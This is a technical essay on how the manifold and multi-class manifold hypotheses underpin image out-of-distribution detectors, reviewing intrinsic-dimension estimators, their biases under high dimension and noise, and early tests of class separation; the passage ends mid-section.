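# The manifold hypothesis and its multi-class version as assumptions in image out-of-distribution detection

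## What the two hypotheses claim and what a detector takes from them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. It is usually wanted for image classifiers. A network trained to classify handwritten digits will also label a photograph of a shoe as one of the ten digits, often with high confidence, because its decision regions cover every possible input, not only those near its training images. An OOD detector computes a score for how unusual an image is, and the system withholds its classification when the score passes a threshold.

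The designer of a detector rarely has examples of every kind of unfamiliar image, so the design usually relies on an assumption about where familiar images lie. The *manifold hypothesis* is that natural high-dimensional data, such as images, concentrate near a surface of much lower dimension. The *multi-class manifold hypothesis* is that different classes lie on disjoint surfaces separated by regions of low density. Each hypothesis can be read strictly or loosely, and a detector that would work under the strict reading may fail under the loose reading.

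### Images as points

A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 784 axes. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension, D. Every image of that size is a point in this space, and the vast majority of these images look like static.

Suppose a camera faces a mug on a turntable in a dark room with one lamp, and only the turntable's angle θ and the lamp's brightness b can change. If g(θ) is the picture at full brightness, every picture the camera can record has the form b·g(θ). These pictures form a surface, and two numbers specify a picture's position on it, even though each picture consists of 784 values. The number of independent directions in which data vary, here two, is the intrinsic dimension, d.

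A manifold is the general form of such a surface. *Algorithms for manifold learning* (Cayton, 2005) defines a d-dimensional manifold as a set in which every point has a neighbourhood that some continuous map, with a continuous inverse, carries onto ordinary d-dimensional space. If the maps are differentiable both ways, the manifold is smooth. Cayton's example is a video of a person turning their head, where each frame has thousands of pixels but only a couple of things change, such as the angle. Narayanan (2018) gives an example from cryo-electron microscopy, which photographs frozen molecules. One such image has 40,000 pixels, but the images of a single molecule lie, apart from noise, near a manifold of three dimensions, one for each axis of rotation.

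On a smooth manifold, slightly turning the mug or brightening the lamp moves the photograph along the surface. The directions of these moves, and all their combinations, are the tangent directions. The remaining 782 directions, perpendicular to the surface, are the normal directions. Lighting up one pixel in the black background is a move in a normal direction, since no setting of the turntable or lamp could produce it.

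The surface contains all the possible pictures, and a probability distribution describes how often each occurs. Suppose the turntable stops at random angles and the lamp varies between half and full brightness. The support of the distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability, which here is the band of the surface with b between 0.5 and 1. A photograph at quarter brightness is outside the support but still on the surface. An image can therefore be foreign to the training data either because it is off the surface or because it is on the surface but outside the support.

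Density is a measure of how thickly the probability lies, and here the familiar notion breaks down. An ordinary density is probability per unit of volume, but a two-dimensional surface has no volume in 784 dimensions, just as a sheet of zero thickness has none in a room. As Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain, one has to integrate over the manifold M itself to recover the probability of a region A:

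$$P(A)=\int_{A\cap M} p(x)\,d\mathrm{vol}_M(x)$$

The p in this formula is probability per unit of surface area, so it is undefined for an image off the surface.

### Where the wording comes from

Cayton stated the manifold hypothesis in its strong form, in which the data points are samples from a low-dimensional manifold. He added that researchers were still studying to what extent real data sets have this structure. In *Sample complexity of testing the manifold hypothesis* (2010), Narayanan and Mitter used a weaker wording, in which the data only tend to lie near such a manifold. They also remarked that knowing the hypothesis is false for some data would be a reason to be cautious about applying methods that rely on it.

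A year later, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues cited both papers in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier* and added a second hypothesis to the first. They write in the introduction that real data probably gather near curved sub-manifolds (manifolds inside a larger space) of much lower dimension, and that each class probably has its own sub-manifolds, with few data points in the space between those of one class and those of another. The second hypothesis has had both a weak and a strong reading from the start, because the abstract of the same paper states it without hedging: "different classes correspond to disjoint manifolds separated by low density".

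To build a classifier, Rifai and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and then rebuilds it from the code, and used it to estimate the tangent directions at each training image. They then penalised the classifier for changing its output along those directions, because small changes along them, such as a slight shift or rotation, do not usually change what an image shows. This method only needs the hypotheses to be roughly right near the training data, and the classifier loses little if they are wrong elsewhere.

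Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, brought both hypotheses into OOD detection, where they used them to generate artificial outliers, and called the second the multi-class manifold hypothesis. They treated both as generic assumptions that hold for a wide range of problems, especially those involving images. This use relies more heavily on the hypotheses than the original one did, because a detector must also judge images far from the training data, where an error in the assumed geometry leads directly to a wrong decision.

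The second hypothesis is older than either name and comes from semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled images can only help if their distribution contains some information about the labels, so researchers had to state what that information was. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), a textbook chapter, gives the usual answer, the cluster assumption that points in the same cluster are likely to be of the same class. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, credits this to a 2000 paper by Seeger. Low-density separation, the assumption that the boundary between two classes runs through a region where data are rare, is equivalent because a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster between two classes.

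Algorithms relied on the idea well before it had a settled name. *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis, 2015) traces one family of them, semi-supervised support vector machines, to work by Vapnik and Sterin in 1977. It places the classifier from *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (Chapelle and Zien, 2005) in the same family. These methods look for a boundary that stays as far as possible from all points, labelled or not.

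The textbook chapter illustrates low-density separation with handwritten 0s and 1s. An image on the boundary between them would probably look like a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes. The chapter also argues more generally that people would be unlikely to have divided objects into classes if those objects formed a densely populated continuum. This argument is persuasive for digits but much less so for labels that deliberately divide a continuum, such as the age group of a face or the stage of a disease in a medical scan.

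The cluster assumption is also the weaker of the two ideas. It allows a class to consist of many separate clusters of any shape or dimension. The same textbook chapter lists the manifold assumption separately, as "different but related". The multi-class manifold hypothesis combines the two assumptions.

### Strong and weak readings of the manifold hypothesis

In its strong form, the manifold hypothesis is that every image the distribution can produce lies exactly on one smooth surface with the same dimension d everywhere. This is easy to violate. Sensor noise disturbs all 784 pixels independently and pushes each photograph of the mug off the surface. If the data set also includes photographs of a plain white ball, the mug images have two dimensions but the ball images have only one, because the ball looks the same from every angle and only its brightness can vary. A stored image also has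 a limited number of brightness levels per pixel, so strictly speaking the possible images are a finite set of isolated points.

Most researchers mean something looser, so this does not trouble them much. *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning*, a draft textbook chapter, says that machine learning uses the word "manifold" far more freely than mathematics does: the data may only be near the manifold, the dimension may vary from place to place, and the notion extends to discrete data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list similar relaxations, including supports with singular points, where the surface has a corner or a crossing. They still defend the exact version as a useful first step that explains a good deal even if it is slightly inaccurate. One relaxation, the *union of manifolds hypothesis*, is that data lie on several disjoint surfaces whose dimensions may differ. The mug and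 the ball fit this hypothesis. Unlike the multi-class version, it does not tie the surfaces to the class labels.

Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, object to the name "manifold hypothesis" because they think it conflates two unrelated properties, being low-dimensional and being a manifold. Three lines that meet at a point, like the letter Y, are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the junction looks like a piece of a line. Conversely, a 999,999-dimensional sphere in million-dimensional space is a manifold but is not low-dimensional in any useful sense. Image collections can easily be Y-shaped. For example, three series of images can start from the same photograph of the mug, one made by turning the mug, one by dimming the lamp and one by moving the camera back. Each series forms a line, and the three lines meet at the first photograph.

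The distinction matters when designing a detector because different methods rely on different assumptions. A method that measures how far an image is from the data needs the data to be low-dimensional, but it still works if the data has a junction. A method that relies on normal directions needs the data to form a manifold, because at the junction of a Y there is no single tangent line to be perpendicular to.

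The weaker hypothesis, that images lie near a low-dimensional surface, means nothing without a limit on how complicated the surface may be, because a single curve that is long enough and winds enough passes close to every point of the image space. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) therefore considers only manifolds of bounded dimension and volume whose reach is not too small. The reach, τ, is the largest distance one can move off the surface along its normals before two normals from different points meet. It is small when the surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself.

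With such limits in place the weak reading becomes testable, at least in principle. Narayanan and Mitter take the average squared distance from the data to the surface as the measure of fit, and ask how many sample images it takes to find a surface nearly as good as the best one. The answer does not depend on D. It does depend on the number of small balls needed to cover the surface, for which they use the bound

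$$U = V\left(\frac{C\,d}{\min(\varepsilon,\tau)}\right)^{d}$$

where V is the largest volume allowed, ε the tolerated error and C a constant. The intrinsic dimension stands in the exponent, and they prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in d. For three-dimensional data such as the microscope images this is manageable. At thirty dimensions the guarantee would ask for more images than anyone will ever collect, so for ordinary photographs researchers have to fall back on less direct evidence.

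Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give two informal arguments for the hypothesis that recur in the literature. The first is that pixel values chosen at random will, for all practical purposes, never form a natural image, so natural images must be sparse in the space. But a sparse set need not have low dimension. When D is 784, a cube with sides half as long as those of the full image space occupies about one part in 10²³⁶ of its volume and still has all 784 dimensions. The second argument is that one can always deform a natural image slightly and get another natural image, which suggests a smooth surface. This argument also requires that most small changes do *not* give a natural image. Whether that holds depends on how large a change one has in mind, since faint noise on every pixel leaves a photograph looking natural.

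*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024), however, points out that the manifold hypothesis cannot hold for independent variables, and that distant pixels may be close to independent even though neighbouring ones depend strongly on each other. If the two ends of a street scene vary independently, their intrinsic dimensions add up. A large photograph of many things could then have a low intrinsic dimension in each small patch but a considerable one as a whole.

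### Strong and weak readings of the multi-class hypothesis

Under the strong reading, the supports of any two classes share no image. Because supports are closed and pixel values are bounded, any two disjoint supports are a positive distance apart, with an empty gap between them. A perfect classifier must also exist, since no image could belong to two classes. A handwritten digit that half of readers take for a 4 and half for a 9 is enough to refute the strong reading.

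The weak reading still holds despite the scrawl, provided that such scrawls are rare, because it only requires the density between classes to be lower than the density within them. In the definition that Pavlidis and colleagues use, a high-density cluster is a connected piece of the region where the density exceeds some level c. The weak hypothesis is then that at some level c no piece contains more than one class. Almost any data set meets this condition if c is high enough, but most of the familiar images then lie outside the pieces.

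A detector can use a gap of some width between class surfaces, but neither "disjoint" nor "low density" guarantees one. Two surfaces placed at random in D dimensions almost never meet if their dimensions add up to less than D, just as two lines drawn at random in a room almost never cross. With 784 dimensions available, low-dimensional class surfaces could therefore be disjoint simply because there is so much room, and they could still be closer together than the noise in the images.

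### How researchers score a detector

Researchers test a detector on two collections of images. The in-distribution images come from the distribution that produced the training data, and the OOD images come from a different one, for example images of classes absent from training. OOD images that closely resemble the training images are called near-OOD and the others far-OOD, though there is no agreed line between the two. MNIST, for example, is a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. For a network trained on it, handwritten letters are near-OOD, while the images of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, which have the same format, are far-OOD.

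Two numbers summarise the result. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. A lower FPR95 is better.

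AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Vernekar and colleagues tested ODIN, an earlier detector that relies on the classifier's confidence, with MNIST as the familiar data. Against Fashion-MNIST, it had an AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR95 of 0.4%. Against handwritten letters, the AUROC was still 94.4%, but the FPR95 was 25.7%, meaning that about one letter in four passed as a digit.

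Neither number reflects how common OOD images are in deployment. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 incoming images are letters and the rest are digits. At the same threshold, ODIN would reject about 74 of the letters and 495 of the digits, so most of its rejections would be wrong.

### What each kind of detector assumes

Four kinds of detector lean on the two hypotheses, and they do not need the same reading of them.

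| Kind of detector | How it judges an image | What it needs from the manifold hypothesis | What it needs from the multi-class hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated outliers | A classifier with an extra "unfamiliar" class, trained on artificial outliers | Close to the strong reading: a smooth surface with definite tangent and normal directions at each training image | Gaps wide enough that an outlier made from one class does not land on another |
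| Distance from the manifold | Error in rebuilding the image from a compressed code | The weak reading: data near something low-dimensional, of roughly the dimension the model allows | Nothing, unless OOD images fall between the classes; then the learned surface must not bridge the gap |
| Density | Estimated probability density at the image | The weak reading only; under the strong one an ordinary density does not exist | The weak reading: lower density between classes |
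| Feature clusters | Distance to the nearest class cluster in a classifier's feature space | Nothing about pixels | Compact, well-separated clusters, but among the network's internal vectors |

Methods that train on generated outliers depend most on an accurate estimate of the manifold. They create the outliers by moving points off the estimated surface, so wherever the estimate is wrong, the classifier learns to reject in-distribution images or accept out-of-distribution ones. For density methods, the score becomes less meaningful the more exactly the manifold hypothesis holds.

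Feature-cluster methods work in feature space, the space of the network's internal vectors, usually those just before its output layer. The best-known version assumes that the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, and scores an image by its distance from the class mean, scaled by the spread of the class in each direction. Vernekar and colleagues object that nothing in training forces the vectors into that shape. They also object that OOD is defined in pixel space, so such a method is only as good as the features the classifier has learned. A network trained to tell ten digits apart need not keep the details that distinguish a letter from all of them, so a letter can land inside a digit's cluster even if the two are far apart in pixel space.

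All four work only if the OOD images also lie away from the familiar ones, in regions where the detector's score is high, and neither hypothesis implies that they do.

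## Measuring the intrinsic dimension of an image dataset

Two of the four kinds of detector require an estimate of d. A designer needs it to decide how many directions at each image count as tangent when generating outliers, or to choose the length of the code when scoring images by reconstruction error. If the estimate is too low, some of the artificial outliers will be ordinary images, and the code will be too short to capture real differences between familiar images. If it is too high, the network may reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones.

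We know d for the mug on the turntable because someone built the scene with two controls, but for photographs collected from the web, researchers have to estimate it from the images.

### Estimates from the distances between neighbours

If the surface around an image x is nearly flat and the density nearly constant, the number of other images within distance r of x is proportional to the volume of a d-dimensional ball, which grows as r^d. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie on a curve and quadruples it if they lie on a sheet. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number by 1,024, so almost all the neighbours in a ball lie close to its edge.

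Levina and Bickel turned this into a maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) in 2004. They modelled the neighbours as a Poisson process, meaning points that fall at random at a given average rate. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give a shorter derivation. Let T_j be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and consider the nearest k. Given T_k, the other k − 1 neighbours are spread evenly through the ball of that radius, so each lies within a fraction u of the radius with probability u^d. The fraction therefore has the density d·u^(d−1). Writing u_j for T_j/T_k, the log-likelihood of the observed distances is, up to a constant,

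$$\ell(d)=(k-1)\log d+(d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log u_j$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat d(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of an image lie at distances 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00. The logarithms of 1.00 divided by each of the first four are 0.223, 0.105, 0.051 and 0.020. Their mean is 0.100, so the estimated dimension is its reciprocal, 10. Some versions of the formula divide by k instead of k − 1, which would give 12.5 here. The difference shrinks as k grows, but it matters when comparing published figures at small k.

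An estimate from five neighbours is very noisy, so researchers combine the estimates from many images. Levina and Bickel averaged them directly. MacKay and Ghahramani pointed out in 2005 that averaging the inverses and inverting the result is better. If two images have mean log ratios of 0.05 and 0.15, their estimates are the inverses, 20 and 6.7, which average 13.3. Averaging the log ratios first gives 0.10 and an estimate of 10. The direct average is too high because a few images whose neighbours are almost equally far away produce very large estimates.

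TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the case k = 2 and uses only the ratio of the second distance to the first. For the image above, that ratio is 0.90/0.80, which gives an estimate of 8.5. An estimate from one ratio is very unreliable, but over a whole data set the logarithms of the ratios should follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, and Facco and colleagues estimate d from that distribution with a straight-line fit. Using only two neighbours keeps the neighbourhood as small as possible, so the surface bends little and the density changes little within it. However, TwoNN depends entirely on the shortest distances in the data, which noise distorts most.

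### Estimates from a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise. In training it learns the score, the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds*, proved that when the noise is faint, the score near the surface points straight toward the nearest point on it, and is therefore normal to the surface.

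To estimate the dimension at one image, the method adds faint noise to it many times (4D times in the experiments) and computes the score at each noisy copy. A singular value decomposition then measures how far these score vectors extend in each of D perpendicular directions. The normal directions have large singular values, and the tangent directions have values close to zero. For the mug, 782 values should be large and two should be close to zero. The method separates the two groups at the largest drop between consecutive values.

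This is expensive for large images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it would take some 600,000 score vectors of that length. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found a cheaper route, called FLIPD. Noise of standard deviation σ spreads the probability into the D − d normal directions, so the density p_σ at a point on the surface falls roughly as σ to the power −(D − d). Hence

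$$d \approx D+\frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(x)}{\partial \log \sigma}$$

for small σ, and a trained diffusion model supplies the slope. FLIPD was the first estimator of this kind fast enough for Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model. Its theory lagged behind its use. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, noted that the original proof covered only flat surfaces. According to *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026), the statistical theory is still developing, and an imperfectly trained model can add errors of its own.

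### Pope and colleagues' estimates for common data sets

The most often quoted figures come from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which applied the MLE, with MacKay and Ghahramani's averaging, to seven image datasets.

| Data set | Content | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
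| SVHN | House numbers | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | Everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of many kinds of object | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 values, so an estimate of 43 is less than 1/3000 of the ambient dimension. The order of the datasets changes slightly with k, although Pope and colleagues write that it does not. CelebA's estimate is below CIFAR-100's at k = 3 and above it at k = 10. Every estimate also rises by at least half between k = 3 and k = 10. One possible cause is near-duplicate images, which make the closest neighbours closer than they would be if the density were even.

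To check the estimator, they needed images of known dimension, so they used BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. They generated images of basenjis, a dog breed, with all but ten of the numbers held at zero. The resulting set of images can have at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled at about ten as the number of images grew. This was a sensible test and better than most earlier work offered, but it only shows that the estimator works near ten dimensions, and the estimates for ImageNet are around 40.

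They also trained classifiers to tell basenjis from beagles, using images generated from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers. The more free numbers, the more training images the classifier needed. Enlarging the images without adding free numbers made almost no difference. So intrinsic dimension matters for learning, whether or not the MLE measures it well.

### Underestimation at high dimension

Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the check at higher dimensions, using generated images of squares and of blurred blobs with 10, 20 or 100 adjustable quantities. The MLE gave between 8 and 9 when the true dimension was 10, between 14 and 17 when it was 20, and between 34 and 40 when it was 100. The diffusion method gave 98 and 100 on the two 100-dimensional sets. The MLE also gave about 34 for points on a 50-dimensional sphere, so an estimate of 34 could mean a true dimension of 50 or 100.

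Schulte and Rügamer found the same pattern under simpler conditions. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of increasing dimension, 20 times for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the MLE. Both estimates fell further below the true dimension as it increased, whichever k they chose for the MLE. The ambient dimension made little difference.

Estimates come out low in high dimensions because points have few close neighbours. Among 5,000 points spread evenly in a ball, the point nearest to the centre is typically about 43% of the way to the edge in ten dimensions and about 92% of the way in a hundred. A neighbourhood meant to be small then takes in most of the data set, and for a point near the edge, much of the neighbourhood is empty. The count of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than r^d, which lowers the estimate. More images help only a little. In Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux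 (2025), *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, the MLE for a 20-dimensional sphere rose from 13.5 with 500 points to 15.1 with 2,000.

Uneven sampling can distort the estimate more than a small sample does. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux concentrated the 2,000 points in some parts of the same sphere, the MLE dropped to 5.7 and TwoNN to 6.4. Photographs are surely spread unevenly over their surface too, since common poses and lighting appear far more often than unusual ones.

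Researchers who know about the bias often call the estimates lower bounds and compare them with each other, assuming the bias is about the same everywhere. Schulte and Rügamer show that this assumption can fail. A typical network layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so it cannot raise the dimension of the data. Yet estimates for the internal vectors of image classifiers commonly rise through the early layers, which means the bias must change from layer to layer. Dimension estimates in any classifier's feature space are likely to have the same problem.

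For MNIST, Stanczuk and colleagues obtained an estimate of 13 to 14 with the MLE, in line with Pope and colleagues, but 152 with the diffusion method and 182 with another method based on a generative model. To decide between these estimates, they trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at a code length of 14 and levelled off near the two higher estimates.

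I would not read the 152 as exact, and the comparison is slightly biased against the MLE. The diffusion figure is the highest found at any sampled image, whereas the MLE is an average, and for the digit 1 alone the diffusion method gave 66. The proof behind the method also assumes that the images lie exactly on the surface. The autoencoder doesn't measure d directly either, since a curved surface can need up to 2d coordinates to keep distinct points from sharing a code. But that would explain only a factor of two, and the gap is a factor of ten. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies the diffusion method to astronomical images, already treats the older figures as severe underestimates.

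### Disagreement between estimators on the same images

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also ran their estimators on two sets of real images. The first is the 6,742 pictures of the digit 1 in MNIST. The second is 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels. Only two camera angles and the lighting vary across the face pictures, so the dimension of that set should be 3.

| Estimator | What it uses | Digit 1 | Face |
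|---|---|---|---|
| TLE | Distances to the neighbours and between them | 7.92 | 4.70 |
| MADA | Radii that hold k/2 and k neighbours | 8.67 | 5.86 |
| MLE | Distances to the nearest k neighbours | 8.97 | 4.34 |
| Wasserstein | How fast two random samples grow alike as they get larger | 9.49 | 4.13 |
| TwoNN | Distances to the nearest two neighbours | 12.98 | 3.49 |
| Local PCA | Number of directions with appreciable variance near each image | 15.41 | 10.05 |
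| CA-PCA | The same, corrected for curvature | 84.66 | 25.71 |

An eighth estimator, DanCo, compares the data with simulated samples of every possible dimension. On these images its estimate was often close to the number of pixels, so Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux instead quote earlier results (9.98 and 4.00) from a modified version.

CA-PCA did surprisingly badly on the face, where its estimate was wrong by a factor of more than eight. On artificial surfaces of known dimension it was among the best of the eight methods, and with 2,000 evenly spread, noiseless points it was almost exact. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux attribute the error on the face to the number of pixels. Each of thousands of directions has a tiny variance, and together these variances distort the estimate, because CA-PCA depends on counting the directions that matter. They still recommend CA-PCA and TwoNN as default choices, but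 warn that CA-PCA can overestimate the dimension of such data. Images are data of this kind, so the recommendation suits other kinds of data better.

It is harder to tell which estimators are wrong about the digit 1, because the accepted range of 8 to 11 given by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux is itself an estimate. Stanczuk and colleagues' estimate of 66 lies far outside that range. The face images are a better test because their three controls are known, but they test only low dimensions, where neighbour-based methods work best.

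### The effect of pixel noise

Sensor noise raises the estimate. If each of 784 pixels has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, two photographs of the same scene are about 0.40 apart, on a scale where switching one pixel from black to white is a distance of 1. The noise hides any turn of the mug that changes the picture by much less than 0.40, and at that scale the neighbours differ in every direction, not just two.

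Using larger neighbourhoods reduces the effect of noise on the estimate, but the surface curves more across them. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call this the noise-curvature dilemma, and collecting more data does not resolve it. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate to points on a five-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in a ten-dimensional space. The TwoNN estimate was 7.0 with 500 points and 7.8 with 2,000. The larger sample made the estimate worse because the nearest neighbours were closer together, at distances where noise dominates.

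In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration on real photographs that noise raises the estimated dimension. They filmed scale models of landscapes in a light-proof box, repeating the same mechanical movements under a bright reference light and at five standard levels of night illumination, so that only the light and the resulting noise differed. Under the reference light, the estimated dimension was about 3.1 with TwoNN and about 2.2 with the MLE (k = 5). The estimates were unchanged under a clear full moon, then rose to about 7 at the second night level, 20 at the third and between 31 and 36 at the fifth, a moonless overcast night. In the features of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the MLE still reached about 25 at the darkest level, so the network had removed only part of the noise.

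Rueff and colleagues take the low reference figures as support for the manifold hypothesis, but the support is weak because the images are video frames. A frame's nearest neighbours are likely to be the frames just before and after it, which lie along a curve whatever the scene contains.

At the fifth level, towards the dark end of the series, the correlation between a frame and its bright counterpart was only 0.23, so the images were mostly noise. Noise that is independent in each pixel has as many dimensions as there are pixels, yet the estimates stayed in the thirties, within the range that Pope and colleagues report for ImageNet. A neighbour-based estimate of 35 is therefore poor evidence that images are low-dimensional. It is also not a strict lower bound on the dimension of the underlying scenes, since the scenes here had not changed.

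### Formal tests of the hypothesis

An estimator returns a number whether or not the data lie near a manifold. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2016) gave an algorithm that tests whether such a manifold exists. The user sets the dimension d, limits on the manifold's volume and reach, and a tolerated mean squared distance ε. With high probability, the algorithm correctly reports either that some d-dimensional manifold fits to within a constant multiple of ε under somewhat looser limits on volume and reach, or that none fits to within a fraction of ε under somewhat stricter limits. For some data, either answer would be correct. Koulakis and Seibold (2026) point out in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* that such guarantees are difficult to use in practice because they depend on the reach and volume, which are unknown for real images.

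In *Manifold Hypothesis*, Choi (2026) examines what noisy data can justify without first assuming a manifold. The method needs at least two noisy observations of each underlying point, such as two photographs of the same unchanged scene. Choi uses the differences between them to estimate the noise level, and then bounds the distance between the averaged observations and the true support, with a stated confidence. Any fitting procedure can then be used to produce a candidate smooth surface. A separate check measures the surface's reach and its distance from the data, and certifies the surface only if both are within limits set in advance. Otherwise the method abstains, which does not mean that no suitable surface exists.

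The certificate for the whole support also assumes that every part of the support carries at least a certain amount of probability. Finite data cannot confirm this, because a rare kind of image may be missing from the sample. Without the assumption, Choi uses images held out of the fitting to certify a weaker result, a limit on the share of the distribution that lies further than a given distance from the surface. For instance, if none of 1,000 held-out images lies beyond that distance, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the distribution does. This result is more useful for a detector that scores distance from a surface, because it bounds how often the detector will reject familiar images.

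Neither certificate proves that the support is a manifold or determines its true dimension. A smooth surface can run close to a support that has branches, edges or solid regions. Choi recovers the true dimension only under conditions that hold at every scale, and a finite sample can't show whether they hold below its smallest scale. Most image collections also contain only one photograph of each scene, so even the weaker guarantees would require collecting new data.

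### A procedure for a new data set

The following steps cost little apart from training a diffusion model. The numerical cut-offs are rules of thumb.

1. Prepare the images exactly as the detector will receive them, at the same resolution. Remove duplicates, since a neighbour at distance zero makes the logarithm infinite, and keep only widely spaced frames from any video.

2. Run TwoNN, and run the MLE with MacKay and Ghahramani's averaging at k = 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Do this for each class as well as for the whole set, because classes can differ in dimension. To choose k, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compute the standard deviation of the estimates over every three consecutive neighbourhood sizes. If the largest of these is more than 1.25 times the smallest, they use the steadiest three, and otherwise they average over all sizes. Then repeat the estimates on a random half of the images.

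3. Run an estimator based on a diffusion model trained on the same kind of image. The normal-direction method is feasible for small images, and FLIPD for large ones. Leave out CA-PCA unless it passes the next step.

4. Run every estimator on synthetic images of known dimension, with the same number of images and pixels as the real set. For low dimensions, Koulakis and Seibold offer two suitable families: simple shapes that vary in size, angle and position (d = 4), and photographed objects that vary in viewing angle, size and rotation within the picture (d = 3). For higher dimensions, use Stanczuk and colleagues' squares and blobs at 10, 20 and 100, or a generator with most of its inputs fixed. Include at least one control whose dimension is several times the estimate for the real images.

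5. Measure the noise by photographing a few unchanging scenes twice, or estimate it from plain areas of the images. Add the same amount to the synthetic images, and then add it once more to the real ones.

A reader should not rely on the resulting number in any of these cases:

- The MLE keeps rising or falling with k and never settles, or it changes by more than about a fifth when half the images are removed.
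- The neighbour-based and diffusion estimates differ by more than a factor of two. If the controls show that the neighbour-based methods saturate, discard those and keep the diffusion estimate as provisional.
- Two controls with very different dimensions give the same reading as the real images, as happened with the 50-dimensional sphere and the 100-dimensional squares.
- The diffusion estimator misses the controls, or its singular values decline gradually with no clear drop.
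- A second dose of noise moves the estimate noticeably. The first dose has then probably moved it too.

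## Testing whether low-density gaps separate the classes

A data set's intrinsic dimension gives no information about how its classes lie relative to one another, because two classes can each lie on a low-dimensional surface and the surfaces can still intersect. Theorists often assume that the classes are separate. For example, *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem* (Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright, 2020) starts from two class curves that never touch and derives how deep a network must be to tell them apart. Whether real image classes are separated in this way is a difficult empirical question.

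### Why a single generator has to bridge a gap

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, using a limitation of image generators. Many generators draw a random vector z from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and use a neural network G to turn it into an image G(z). The support of a Gaussian is the whole space of vectors, which is connected, meaning it is all in one piece. The network is continuous, so a small change in z makes a small change in the image.

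Suppose the generator turns one vector into a picture of a 2 and another into a picture of an 8. Every point on the straight line between the two vectors is also a possible input, and as the input moves along the line, the picture changes continuously from a 2 to an 8. Some of the pictures in between are neither digit. If the real data contain no such pictures, producing them is an error that further training cannot entirely remove.

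Brown and colleagues prove that if a generator G is continuous and its source distribution has connected support, the support of the generated images is also connected. That support consists of all G(z), for z in the source's support, together with their limit points. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, and adding limit points keeps it connected. Using a mixture of ten Gaussians as the source does not avoid this, because each Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so the mixture's support is still connected.

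### One generator per class against one for everything

If classes lie on separate surfaces, a set of generators each trained on one class should do better than a single generator trained on all of them. Brown and colleagues tested this with Wasserstein autoencoders (WAEs), which are autoencoders that can also turn random codes into new images. Each code had 20 numbers. To generate an image from the set of single-class generators, they picked a class at random, with probability proportional to its size, and ran that class's generator.

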